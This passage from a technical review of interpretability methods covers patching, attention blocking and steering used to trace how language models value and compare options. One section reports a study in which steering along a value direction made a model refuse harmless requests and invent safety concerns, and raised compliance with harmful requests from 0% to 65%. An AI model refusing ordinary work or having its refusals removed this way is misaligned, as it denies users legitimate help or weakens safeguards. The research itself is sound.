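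They then tried to reproduce the patches without copying donor states. Their method approximates a state as a sum of word-and-role pairs, such as "linguist" in the role of subject, and constructs a patch from the difference between two such pairs. The constructed patches gave almost the same map as ordinary ones, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models. In this task, patching therefore acts much like exchanging one word for another within a fixed role. The model only has to repeat a word, so the experiment also shows that an effect can move from content tokens to the final token without any comparison. The same movement in a choice prompt would show little more than that information about the options reached the final token.

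The effect can fade without clearly reappearing elsewhere. In the object-counting image models studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patching one object's token into an image that should contain four objects raised the predicted count from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8, but the count fell back to 1 in layers 9 to 11. Also patching in a second object's token raised the count to 3, but only in layers 6 and 7, and no combination of three object tokens restored the count of 4.

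We learn almost nothing about where the model compares the options from a strong effect at the answer position in a late layer. After the last layer, the state at that position alone determines the scores, so copying it gives an effect of exactly 1 for every pair of prompts and every task. One or two layers earlier, the model has little left to compute, and the effect will usually be close to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component in a late layer has already received the results of everything it depends on, so restoring it can restore the behaviour while all the earlier steps remain altered. A comparison made at the second option and copied to the end would produce the same late-layer effect as one made at the end. The informative parts of the map are the earliest layer at which the answer position has an effect and the other positions that have an effect before that layer.

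Late patches can also push the answer without restoring the model's judgement. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied language models that accept speech but often fail to use tone of voice, for example to tell a question from a statement. They replaced the answer-position state with that of a matching recording, at the layer where the category was most readable. The answers shifted in the predicted direction, but the patch pushed answers generally towards one category and did not selectively restore the right answer. In a choice experiment, the corresponding check is whether a late patch moves the answer towards the donor's choice or favours "B" whatever the donor chose.

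### One layer, many layers or one component

After a patch at a single layer, later layers can still change the state at that position. If a researcher copies the donor's end-of-turn state at layer 12, layer 13 still reads the recipient's option tokens and may write the recipient's information back. Patching the position at every layer prevents this, so everything that later positions read from it comes from the donor. The all-layer patch therefore tests how much the position can contribute in total, while single-layer patches show at which layers it contributes. An all-layer patch is uninformative at the answer position because it includes the final layer, where the effect must be 1.

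Patching several neighbouring layers at once can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several layers together to study factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared that method with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum, respectively. They suggest that a window may stop altered information from entering between its layers, or that several layers may together produce an effect that none produces alone. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

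Researchers can also choose which part of the computation to replace. The residual stream contains everything written at a position so far, so the effect of replacing it at the answer position usually rises and then stays high. Replacing only one layer's attention output, a(i, l) in the earlier equation, changes just what that layer brought in from other positions, so the effect should peak at the layers where information arrives. Replacing the output of the one-position network, m(i, l), changes what the layer computed at the position itself. If the model compares the options at the end of the prompt, a plausible pattern is a peak in attention outputs as the option information arrives, followed by a peak in the one-position networks as they combine it. Attention heads can also do part of the comparing, so the absence of this pattern would be only weak evidence against a comparison there.

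An attention output is a sum over heads, so patching one head at a time can show which heads carry the information. Their attention weights show where they read it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, then moving to smaller components, and finally patching *paths*, where the replaced output of one component reaches only one chosen later component. A head that reads the poem may influence the answer only through a second head, or it may influence the answer directly while the second head only strengthens or weakens its signal. These two cases look alike in an ordinary sweep, but path patching distinguishes them.

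### Blocking attention to test a route

A sweep shows that information is at one position in early layers and at another in later ones, but the route between them must be inferred. *Attention blocking* tests that route. For each position, attention gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. To stop position j from reading position i, the researcher sets i's score at j to minus infinity before the conversion, in some or all layers, so that its weight becomes 0. Ok and Lee used this kind of blocking to stop option tokens from attending to the passage.

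Three blocks would be informative in the poem prompt:

- Stop the bug fix's tokens from reading the poem's. If the model compares the options while reading the second, its choice should become much less sensitive to what the first option is.
- Stop the end of the prompt from reading the poem's tokens. If the model brings the options together only at the end, this should have the larger effect.
- Stop the end of the prompt from reading the newline after each option as well. The model may first gather an option's content at the newline, in which case the second block alone would leave a detour open.

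Blocking a position increases the remaining weights, which still sum to 1. In the earlier three-token example, blocking "refund" would raise the weight on "order" from 44.0% to 63.7%. Some of the change in the output may come from this extra weight, so a fair control blocks the same number of irrelevant positions with similar weights.

A less targeted method replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on all the positions it can read. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) did this to sets of 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer, to test whether a model's recovery from corrupted input depended on them. The head can no longer select among positions, but it still receives information from all of them. The method can identify a layer that matters without showing which position supplied the information.

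Patching tests whether a state is enough to change the model's choice, while blocking tests whether the model needs a particular route for information. If copying the second option's states flips the answer, but blocking those states' access to the first option leaves the choice unchanged, the model probably has another way to compare the options.

### Patching only the coordinate along a direction

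To move a value without moving the rest of the state, a researcher can replace a single coordinate. Let w be the value direction found by a probe, and let u = w/‖w‖ be the same direction scaled to length 1. With h(r) for the recipient's state and h(d) for the donor's, the patched state is

h′ = h(r) + [(h(d) − h(r)) · u] u

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two states along u. The patched state has the donor's coordinate along u and keeps everything else from the recipient. Copying the whole state instead gives h′ = h(d).

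Suppose a state has two coordinates, the first for value and the second for topic. The recipient's state is (1.4, 3) and the donor's is (−0.6, −2). The whole-state patch gives (−0.6, −2), while the one-coordinate patch gives (−0.6, 3), which combines the donor's value with the recipient's topic.

Patching only the value coordinate can help separate early from late valuing. If the model values options at their own tokens, exchanging that coordinate there should shift the choice, provided the exchange is made in layers before later positions read it. If those tokens carry only a description of the option, patching the whole state should shift the choice, but patching the one coordinate should not. However, a null result could also mean that the probe found a direction the model doesn't use, or that the model spreads value over several directions.

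The donor determines the size of the change, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it. Multiplying the added term by a factor k allows intermediate steps, where k = 0 leaves the recipient unchanged and k = 1 makes the full exchange. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed single neurons this way in models that judged statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fully exchanging one neuron removed 53% of the total effect on the judgement. The contributions of later components changed almost linearly between k = 0 and k = 1, then levelled off beyond k = 1. A graded response between k = 0 and k = 1 is better evidence than a response that appears only after a large change.

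In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two states typically differ along a random direction by about 1/64 of the full distance between them. Exchanging their coordinates along a random direction as a control will therefore do almost nothing, which makes any chosen direction look special. A fairer control moves the state along the random direction by the same distance that the exchange moves it along the chosen one.

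### False readings

A whole-state patch inserts a vector that the model produced, but on a different prompt. For example, patching the final position in a swapped pair gives later layers a final state from the prompt that lists the bug fix first and option-token states from the prompt that lists the poem first, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces.

One-coordinate patches can also create an abnormal vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. They call this departure harmless if later layers ignore it, because the output doesn't change. It is harmful to claims about how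 the model normally works if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use. A direction can pass a patching test by activating such a pathway, a problem known as the subspace illusion.

Random noise is a more obvious way to produce abnormal states. In Zhang and Nanda's name task, certain heads copy the right name to the output, and in normal runs they gave it 58% of their attention on average. When the altered prompt swapped the names, these heads worked as usual with the roles reversed. With noise instead of a swap, they gave 26% of their attention to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using real alternative prompts wherever possible. With such prompts, the prominent middle-layer peak for factual recall in GPT-2 XL was between a fifth and a half as high as with noise.

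In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often ordinary patches succeed through abnormal activity. They used four models of up to 7 billion parameters on grammar and pronoun tasks, and three of those models on a name task. After each successful patch, they forced later neurons at the final position back into the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. No successful whole-state patch lost more than a typical normal margin. But when they tried the test on pathways they had planted, it caught 80 to 94% of cases where single neurons left their normal range, and at most 2.6% of cases where only the combination of neurons was abnormal. They also found that the distance between a patched state and natural states poorly predicted which successes were genuine.

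#### Components that compensate

A weak effect can also mislead, because other layers may compensate for a disabled component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, disabling a component that adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower the total by only 0.3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour in several model families, but the compensation was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

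Components that compensate for disabled ones are hard to find by disabling them one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small that the name task doesn't primarily rely on, eight of which are known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone placed a known backup above another head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were disabled did so 94% of the time. The effects of replacing heads also aren't additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in that model, but by about 4.7 when they replaced only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

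Ahmad and colleagues argue that backups are already active in a normal run, rather than switching on in response to damage. In their true-or-false task, many later components normally oppose the main signal, and they oppose it less as it weakens. Of 81 later components they examined in four models, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. The rescaling of the state before the output, to which Rushing and Nanda had attributed part of the compensation, explained at most 4.5% of the effect in these data. The straight-line response is good evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' account in this task. However, they selected components whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that opposes the signal may not hold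 more widely.

Under both accounts, a head can matter even if disabling it has only a small effect. Patching all of an option's tokens is less vulnerable to this problem, because backup heads that read those tokens also receive the donor's information. But a copy of the original information stored elsewhere, such as at the newline after the option, can still preserve the original choice. Patching both places together tests for this.

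#### Layers that never read the patched state

A sweep can also show a blank region because of how the model is built. Attention reads a position through two vectors computed from its state: a *key*, which helps to set the weight, and a *value*, which supplies the content and is unrelated to option value. Normally every layer computes new keys and values. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* notes an exception in Gemma-4-E4B-it, which has 42 layers. Its final 18 take their keys and values from lower layers instead of computing new ones. As a result, from layer 23 onwards, nothing reads the updated states at any position except the last.

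Patching or steering this model's option tokens at layer 25 will have no effect, whatever their states contain. On a map, the effect at the option tokens would end by layer 23 at the latest, a little over halfway through the model. Later layers may still use the options, though, because they can read the older keys and values up to the final layer. The same limit applies to the end-of-turn token whenever other tokens follow it in the prompt. It also makes the check described earlier unreliable at layer 25, because copying the donor's states at every position leaves the recipient's older keys and values in place and may not reproduce the donor's output.

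## Value signals at the option tokens

Gilg and colleagues have run the most direct test so far of whether a value signal at the option tokens can change a choice. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer chat model. They trained a probe to predict a task's fitted value from the model's internal states, then added the probe's direction to the task tokens in choice prompts.

### Reading value from a prompt with one task

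The study used 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real requests to a chatbot, short instructions, competition mathematics problems, harmful requests, and prompts that put two values in conflict. Gilg and colleagues gave the model two tasks at a time, and it chose one and started on it. They fitted a value to each task with the same kind of random-utility model as Mazeika and colleagues.

To train the probe, they gave the model each task alone, as an ordinary request with no mention of a choice, and saved the residual stream at the end-of-turn token. On tasks outside its training set, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the fitted values. When they left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation was still about 0.83.

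A probe could perform this well by recognising the type of task. If the model usually picks fiction over harmful requests, a probe that detects fiction will predict value. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that summarises a text's content as a vector. The Gemma probe did better, and its lead widened on unseen topics. The baseline probe was also trained to predict the fitted values, so it isn't purely descriptive.

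Better evidence comes from keeping the task's text the same and changing what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues gave the model ten-sentence biographies of a character to play. The biographies in each pair differed in one sentence. For example, one character was fascinated by TED talks on AI and the other found them dull. In 36 of 40 pairs, the task that matched the changed sentence ranked first among 50 tasks on the probe's measure. The probe might still be detecting that the task matches an interest mentioned earlier, which is a descriptive feature of the context, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't hold every such feature fixed.

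The probe predicts value best near the end of the prompt. Its accuracy was similar at the end-of-turn token and the next few tokens, but visibly lower when Gilg and colleagues averaged the vectors over the task's tokens. Averaging may explain part of that gap, since the first words of a request often come before whatever makes it attractive. The option tokens still contain some information about value that the probe can read.

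### Steering the tokens of each task

The steering test asks whether the model's choice responds to this direction at the option tokens. It went as follows:

1. Put two tasks in a prompt that tells the model to begin its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then complete the task it chose.
2. As the model processes the prompt, add the value direction to the residual stream at layer 23, at every token of one task. The strength c is a fraction of the average length of the vectors at that layer.
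3. Subtract the same amount at every token of the other task.
4. Record which task the model chooses, then repeat with the tasks in the opposite order and with other values of c.

Gilg and colleagues did this for 150 pairs of tasks, balanced between pairs with two benign tasks, two harmful tasks and one of each. As c went from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability that the model chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Steering with a random direction had no effect.

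They chose layer 23 from an earlier sweep on 50 pairs. Two of those pairs also appear in the later set of 150, and 38 of the 150 contain at least one task from the earlier sweep. They also chose ±0.06 as the endpoint after seeing the results. The exact range is therefore exploratory, but these decisions are unlikely to account for an effect this large.

Steering only one task had about half the effect of steering both. The chance of choosing the steered task changed by 0.498 between the most negative and most positive steering. This total change was similar for all three kinds of pair, but the contributions from adding and subtracting the direction differed. When at least one task was harmful, adding the direction raised the chance about as much as subtracting it lowered the chance. When both tasks were benign, adding it left the chance near 0.5, and nearly all of the change came from subtracting.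 Steering the model away from one benign task is therefore almost enough to make it choose the other, and boosting the other may add little when both are steered.

One explanation is that the direction partly tracks whether the model finds a task acceptable at all. In the same study, subtracting it throughout a prompt made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns about them. Adding it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. If two benign tasks are already fully acceptable, adding the direction can do little to raise either. This would also explain why adding it to one of two benign tasks raised that task's chance of being chosen above 0.7 when the model played an evil character that disliked benign tasks. The near-total control in the main result may therefore come partly from marking a task as unacceptable, which is a cruder effect than shifting a graded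 preference.

The effect depends on which tokens carry the signal. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues used nine long prompts that asked for routine business work. Each prompt had a version with an ethical problem, such as a tip to a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and a benign version with an ordinary detail in its place. Subtracting the direction over the ordinary detail made the model raise an ethical concern in 49% of runs, compared with 2% when it was subtracted over a neutral stretch of similar length elsewhere in the prompt. The model apparently connects the signal with the text at those positions rather than becoming more negative about the whole prompt.

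#### The causal window

The researchers trained a separate probe at each of 20 layers and used it to steer the model at that layer on both tasks, to find where steering works. The steering effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. They give layers 17 to 26 as the causal window, but the probes read value best at layers 26 to 35.

The two ranges differ because the probes read the end-of-turn token, while steering changes the option tokens, and information has to travel from the options to the end of the prompt. This order is consistent with a separate result in the same model, where copying the end-of-turn state changes choices mainly at layers 28 to 34.

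The top of the window suggests the layer by which later positions have finished reading the tasks. The bottom, layer 17, need not be where the model starts to represent value at these tokens. A vector added at layer 10 should still be in the residual stream at layer 20, but it may have little effect there for two reasons. Probes from the early layers point almost at right angles to those from the late layers, so later layers may not respond to an early probe's direction. Vectors in the residual stream also usually grow longer with depth, so an addition scaled to layer 10 would be relatively small by layer 20.

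### Why an earlier version found a much weaker effect

An earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that steering shifted the probability of choosing task A by only about 17 percentage points and called the evidence for a causal role weak. Both versions used Gemma-3-27B and added the direction to one task while subtracting it from the other.

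| | Forum report | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to train the probe | 10,000 | drawn from a pool of 6,000 |
| Token where the probe was trained | start of the model's turn | end of the user's turn |
| Layer of the probe used for steering | 31 | 23 |
| Test pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs balanced by harm |
| Strength | 3% of vector length | up to 6% |
| Result | shift of about 17 points | from about 1% to about 99% |

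The layer is the most likely reason for the difference. The forum report doesn't give a separate layer for the steering, so the direction was presumably added at layer 31, which is above the causal window. By that layer, later positions would already have received most of the information they get from the option tokens. The change of training token probably mattered little, because probes at neighbouring tokens around the turn boundary are almost equally accurate.

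The choice of pairs may have contributed too. The forum report selected pairs where the model chose task A between 20% and 80% of the time, averaged over both orders. These include near-ties and pairs where the model always picks the first task, whichever it is. In the second kind, each choice is nearly certain, and steering has to overcome this habit as well as any preference. The results are also on different scales. The 17 points appear to be a shift from the unsteered baseline, and the comparable figure in the later paper would be about 49.

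In the forum report, the model also rated single tasks. Steering the task's own tokens had no noticeable effect on the ratings, while steering the token that opens the model's turn changed them in two of three answer formats. A direction added at layer 31 would probably come too late to work at the task tokens but still in time to work at the token that opens the model's turn, so these results don't show that value matters only at the end of the prompt. Repeating the rating test at layer 23 would settle the question.

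### Responding to a signal and writing one

The steering results show that the model can use a value signal at the option tokens, but not that it normally puts one there. The steering direction came from the end-of-turn token of single-task prompts, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to respond. An attention head applies the same weights at every position, so a head that picks up a favourable signal at the end of a request may also pick it up from the word "poem" when a researcher adds it there, even if the word carries no such signal in ordinary runs.

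The steered model may also be responding to a signal much stronger than any it produces itself. The residual stream in this model has 5,376 dimensions. If a vector's length were spread evenly over all of them, its coordinate along any one direction would typically be about 1.4% of its length. Steering at 6% adds more than four times that amount at every token of one task and subtracts as much from the other. Real vectors are not spread evenly, and the natural variation along the value direction may be larger. To check whether the steering is too strong, it could be compared with the difference along this direction between the tokens of liked and disliked tasks in unsteered choice prompts.

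The direction might represent something other than value. A commenter on the forum report suggested that it could mark text likely to be the focus of the answer, and Gilg and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in its context. Asking the model which task it would rather avoid, instead of which it would rather do, would help distinguish value from prominence. If the direction represents value, adding it to the poem should make the model less likely to name the poem as the task to avoid. If it represents prominence, the model should name the poem more often under both questions.

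Later experiments in the same paper give further reason for caution, since removing the direction barely changed Gemma's choices and steering had little effect in Qwen-3.5-122B.

### The patch that would show it

To test whether the model writes a value signal at the option tokens, a researcher could copy an option's token states from a prompt where the option has the same wording but earlier text makes the model like it less. For example, both prompts could offer the poem as A and the bug fix as B. The recipient prompt would begin with "You find pottery tedious", and the donor prompt with "You find poetry tedious". Suppose the model answers "A" to the recipient and "B" to the donor. The researcher would then copy the donor's states for "Write a poem about rain" into the recipient at every layer up to 26, so that those tokens can't pick up the recipient's opening sentence again.

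If the model computes each option's value at that option's tokens, the poem's tokens now carry a low value, and the answer should move towards "B". If those tokens only describe a short creative task about weather, then at the end of the prompt the model will combine that description with the recipient's sentence about pottery, and the answer should stay "A". Replacing the whole option can't distinguish these two cases.

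Even if the choice moved towards "B", the poem's tokens might still carry only the description "this is the thing the prompt called tedious", which the model turns into a value at the end. Copying just the coordinate along the value direction would test this further and keep the change to a size that the model produces on its own. If the whole-state patch had no effect, that would count against early valuing, at least for preferences that come from an instruction. The model's default preferences may work differently, so the experiment would also need other ways of changing an option's value.

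No published study appears to have run this patch on fitted task preferences. The closest design is Ok and Lee's patch from passage-first to passage-last prompts, which leaves the option text unchanged. On one set of reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the patch raised average accuracy from 49.6% to 62.2%, closing about half of the gap to the passage-first prompt. The option tokens may have carried a judgement that the option is correct, or facts from the passage that the model compares with the option later, but both concern correctness rather than preference.

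Eliasof patched a single option in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He replaced one candidate answer in a multiple-choice prompt with another text of the same length in tokens, then copied only that candidate's states into the original prompt, near the layer where the prompt's vectors are most compressed. To measure preference, he compared the probabilities the models assigned to the full text of the replacement and of each original candidate as a continuation. The replacement gained 3.7 units of average log-probability per token relative to the best original candidate, and became the top choice in 9.9% of cases.

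The controls make it doubtful that this reflects a change in an option's value. Copying in the states of an unrelated candidate had little effect on the replacement's score, as expected. But writing the replacement's states over an equally long stretch of background text had nearly as large an effect as writing them over the candidate, with a difference of only about 0.5 units. A signal of an option's value should matter most where the prompt lists that option. A simpler explanation is that language models often repeat text from their prompts, so states that carry the replacement's words make those words more probable wherever the states are placed. Testing the choice of a label such as "A", instead of the probability of the option's text, would avoid this problem.

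### Whether the second option's tokens carry a comparison

Under hypothesis 2, the tokens of the second option encode both its own value and the result of comparing it with the first. The Gemma-3-27B probe can't be expected to detect this result, since it was trained on prompts with only one task. Steering both tasks at once also doesn't show where the model compares them.

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from a simpler kind of choice. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. After one worked example, their prompt reads "The maximum of y1 and y2 is", with two-digit numbers in place of the symbols. They traced these steps:

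1. By layer 13, the model represents the size of each number along a direction at that number's own position.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's size to the second number's position, whatever the numbers are.
3. The residual stream there now contains the sum v1·f1(y1) + v2·f2(y2), where v1 and v2 are nearly perpendicular directions and f1 and f2 are functions of the two numbers.
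4. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results.
5. After layer 15, a single direction at the second number's position represents which number is larger.

Changing the state along that last direction changed the model's answer, and holding 12 of the comparing neurons fixed greatly weakened the effect of patching the two number directions. The model had therefore compared the numbers before it processed the word "is". It stored the position of the larger number rather than the number itself. When the researchers copied states from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered "3", the number in the first position, instead of "60". With three numbers, the model marked at the second whether it was larger than the first, and at the third whether it was the largest of all. It combined these results at the end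 of the prompt.

Experiments on measurements with units found a similar location but a different kind of comparison. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the causal effects on the comparison were concentrated at the last token of the second quantity. The model seemed to rely on two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, rather than convert both lengths to a common scale. For metric lengths that were nearly equal, these cues explained 76% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one answer, while the true lengths explained about 4%. Across all metric lengths, the cues explained 82% and the true lengths 69%.

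If choices between tasks work this way, the model might compare the poem and the bug fix separately on effort, interest and acceptability, and add up the results. It would then not need to represent a single value for either option at that option's tokens. All three hypotheses assume that the model reduces each option to one value before comparing them. Even if that were false, a fitted utility would still summarise the choices reasonably well.

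Numbers may be easier to compare early than task descriptions. A two-digit number takes only a couple of tokens, only its size matters, and the prompt sets up the comparison before the numbers appear. A task description can run to many tokens, and its last word may change how attractive the task is. The model would have to wait until the end of the second description or revise its comparison as it reads. Wong and colleagues found a correctness signal after the last option in multiple-choice questions, but that doesn't show which of these the model does.

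#### Why a probe alone can't settle it

One could train a probe on the second option's tokens to predict which option wins. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) compares two ways of reading from a model's internal states which of two numbers is larger. The first predicts the size of each number separately and compares the predictions. The second trains a probe directly on which number is larger. Direct probes generally did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the separate predictions was no better than chance.

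This suggests that the states contain a comparison, but the calculation in Hindupur and colleagues shows why the evidence isn't conclusive. Once the attention head has added the first number's size to the second number's position, a linear probe can read which number is larger by subtracting one coordinate from the other, even though the model hasn't compared them at that point. A direct probe can also be more accurate than two separate predictions simply because it learns to make that subtraction accurate, while the separate predictions each have their own error.

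Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew for a similar reason an earlier claim that a model stores preference as a comparison. The study tried to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. The earlier claim rested on a probe trained on the difference between two replies, which did far better than one trained on single replies. But the difference probe's score is w·h(A) − w·h(B), so it scores each reply separately and then subtracts. With corrected methods, the two probes picked the preferred reply 61.5% and 60.8% of the time. A small nonlinear network that took both replies as input together beat one that scored them separately by only 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4.

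Kirin also shows that evaluating in only one order can give a misleading score. A trained evaluator scored 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. A probe for the winner at the second option's tokens could learn a similar position bias, so it needs testing in both orders.

#### A test for preferences

The design of the number experiment would carry over to tasks: change only the first option, then patch the last tokens of the second. If this changes the answer, and the control with an equally valued replacement does not, two further steps would help to show whether those tokens carry a comparison:

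- Use first options whose values rise in small steps from well below the bug fix to well above it. A signal for the winner should change sharply where the first option overtakes the second, while a copied value should change gradually.
- Find the attention heads that bring the information to the second option, and the neurons that respond to it. If holding those neurons fixed removes the patch's effect, as it largely did for numbers, the model is probably computing something there and not just passing a description along.

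A quicker check is to steer each task alone and find the layer at which steering stops working. If the model compares the tasks while processing the second one, information from the first task has to reach the second task's tokens before the result reaches the end of the prompt. Steering the first task should then stop working at an earlier layer than steering the second. If the model compares the tasks only at the end of the prompt, both should stop working at about the same layer. The published range of layers where steering works can't distinguish these cases, because Gilg and colleagues found it by steering both tasks together. A difference between the tasks wouldn't prove that the model compares them at the second task's tokens, since those tokens could just be relaying information about the first task.

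## Tracing a changed cost, reward or delay to the answer

A researcher can change an option's cost, reward or delay with one number or one sentence, which makes these easier to control than the appeal of a task. Researchers have traced changes in the fee for expert help, in promised pain or pleasure, and in the deadline on an investment.

### A fee for expert help

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, by Jiahao You and colleagues, includes a patching experiment on Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Each prompt gives a science question with four possible answers and a fifth option to consult an expert. It also gives the expert's accuracy and the cost of consulting in points. A correct answer earns 1 point whether it comes from the model or the expert, and the model loses the points for consulting even if the expert is wrong. Consulting an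 expert who is right 80% of the time at a cost of 0.1 points therefore earns 0.7 points on average, so a model that maximised its score would consult this expert whenever its own chance of being right was below 70%.

The model replies with one digit. Its decision margin is

m = log P(ask) − log P(likeliest of the four answers)

and it asks when m is above 0. You and colleagues traced three changes to the prompt: introducing a small cost, raising it until every request loses points, and describing the cost as a wait. For each change, they copied the residual stream at one position between two versions of the prompt for the same question. One site was the last token of the number that states the cost. The other was the last token of the prompt, which they call the response position. They chose one layer for each site using 128 questions from another collection, then ran the test on 512 new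 questions. At the response position they considered only the lower 90% of the network, which leaves out the final layers, where a patch succeeds whatever the task.

They corrected each patch's effect by subtracting the effect of a random change of the same size at the same place. The patch also had to work in both directions. If a cost makes the model more likely to ask, copying the state from the prompt with a cost into the prompt without one should raise the margin, and the reverse copy should lower it. A patch that pushed the model towards asking regardless of which prompt the state came from would raise the margin both times and fail. Three models, two sites, three changes and two sets of wording and numbers gave 36 comparisons, of which 18 passed in both directions. A pass means that the margin reliably moved in the expected direction, though the patch may not have reproduced the full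 effect of the changed prompt.

In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, patching at either the cost number or the response position reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. In all three models, patching at the response position reproduced the effect of describing the cost as a wait, but patching at the cost number did not.

When a cost appears, the number changes, so copying the state at that number is close to retyping it. An effect there shows that later positions get the cost from its own token, which must happen in any model that responds to the number. When the cost becomes a wait, the number stays the same and only the words around it change. Copying the state at the number had no effect in this case, so the information about waiting probably reaches the end of the prompt from the words that mention the wait, without passing through the number. If so, the model doesn't combine the amount and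 its description into a single cost at the number before sending it on.

The model might still combine them somewhere before the end. You and colleagues scanned the last token of the terms when choosing their sites, but left it out of the final test. That token serves as an option boundary for the offer of help, so it would be a natural place for a summary. They also tested the cost number at only one layer, chosen for its average effect over all three changes, so they could have missed a signal about waiting at another layer.

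It is also doubtful that the traced signal is a lowered value. On these questions, introducing a cost of 0.1 points raised asking by 5.0 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.2 in SmolLM3-3B. Following expected scores would have reduced asking by 12.9 and 11.7 percentage points, respectively. The patches therefore reproduced an increase in asking where a cost should have caused a decrease, perhaps because mentioning a cost draws attention to the offer. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, asking fell by 1.1 percentage points, with an interval that included zero, so there was little effect to trace. Also, nothing in that model reads the cost number's updated state from layer 23 upwards.

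A separate test with numbers alone suggests that reading a cost and using it are different steps. All seven models in the wider study identified the stated cost at least 97.4% of the time. When they had to work out from the accuracies and the cost which action had the higher expected score, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. A causal effect at the cost number is therefore consistent with a model reading the number accurately but still valuing the offer poorly.

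### Pain and pleasure

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, told language models to win as many points as possible, but said that some choices would also bring pain or pleasure. Several models gave up points to avoid the pain or gain the pleasure, and they did so more as the stated intensity rose. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for the internal states behind such choices in Gemma-2-9B-it, but did not treat their results as evidence that the model feels anything.

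In their version, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Pain prompts add that choosing 3 brings a moment of pain, with an intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or as a phrase such as "very mild". Pleasure prompts attach pleasure to 2. (The printed template, read literally, would attach it to 3, but the task description and the table of choices both say 2.) Before looking inside the model, Bianco and Shiller sampled its answers:

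| Prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feeling mentioned | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pain on 3, as a number | 494 | 0 | 500 |
| Pain on 3, in words | 393 | 2 | 400 |
| Pleasure on 2, as a number | 486 | 4 | 500 |
| Pleasure on 2, in words | 1 | 397 | 400 |

The model avoided the mildest pain about as reliably as the worst. This behavior is closer to following a rule against choosing pain than to trading pain off against points.

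#### What the probes could read

At the last token, a linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first or second layer onwards. This result is weak for three reasons. First, the templates produce only 36 different prompts, and Bianco and Shiller scored each probe on the prompts it was fitted to. A linear probe with thousands of coordinates can separate almost any labelling of so few points. Second, the prompts differ in an obvious word, and a single layer of attention can bring "pain" or "pleasure" to the last token. Third, the baseline meant to measure how much surface wording contributes is hard to trust. It is a classifier that counts words, so it should also separate the two sets perfectly, but it scored only 0.741 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and only after its predictions were reversed.

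The probes also detected intensity. At the last token, they accounted for up to 80% of the variation in numerical pain and 83% in numerical pleasure. Intensity was therefore readable, but it hardly changed the model's choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in agents.

#### What the interventions changed

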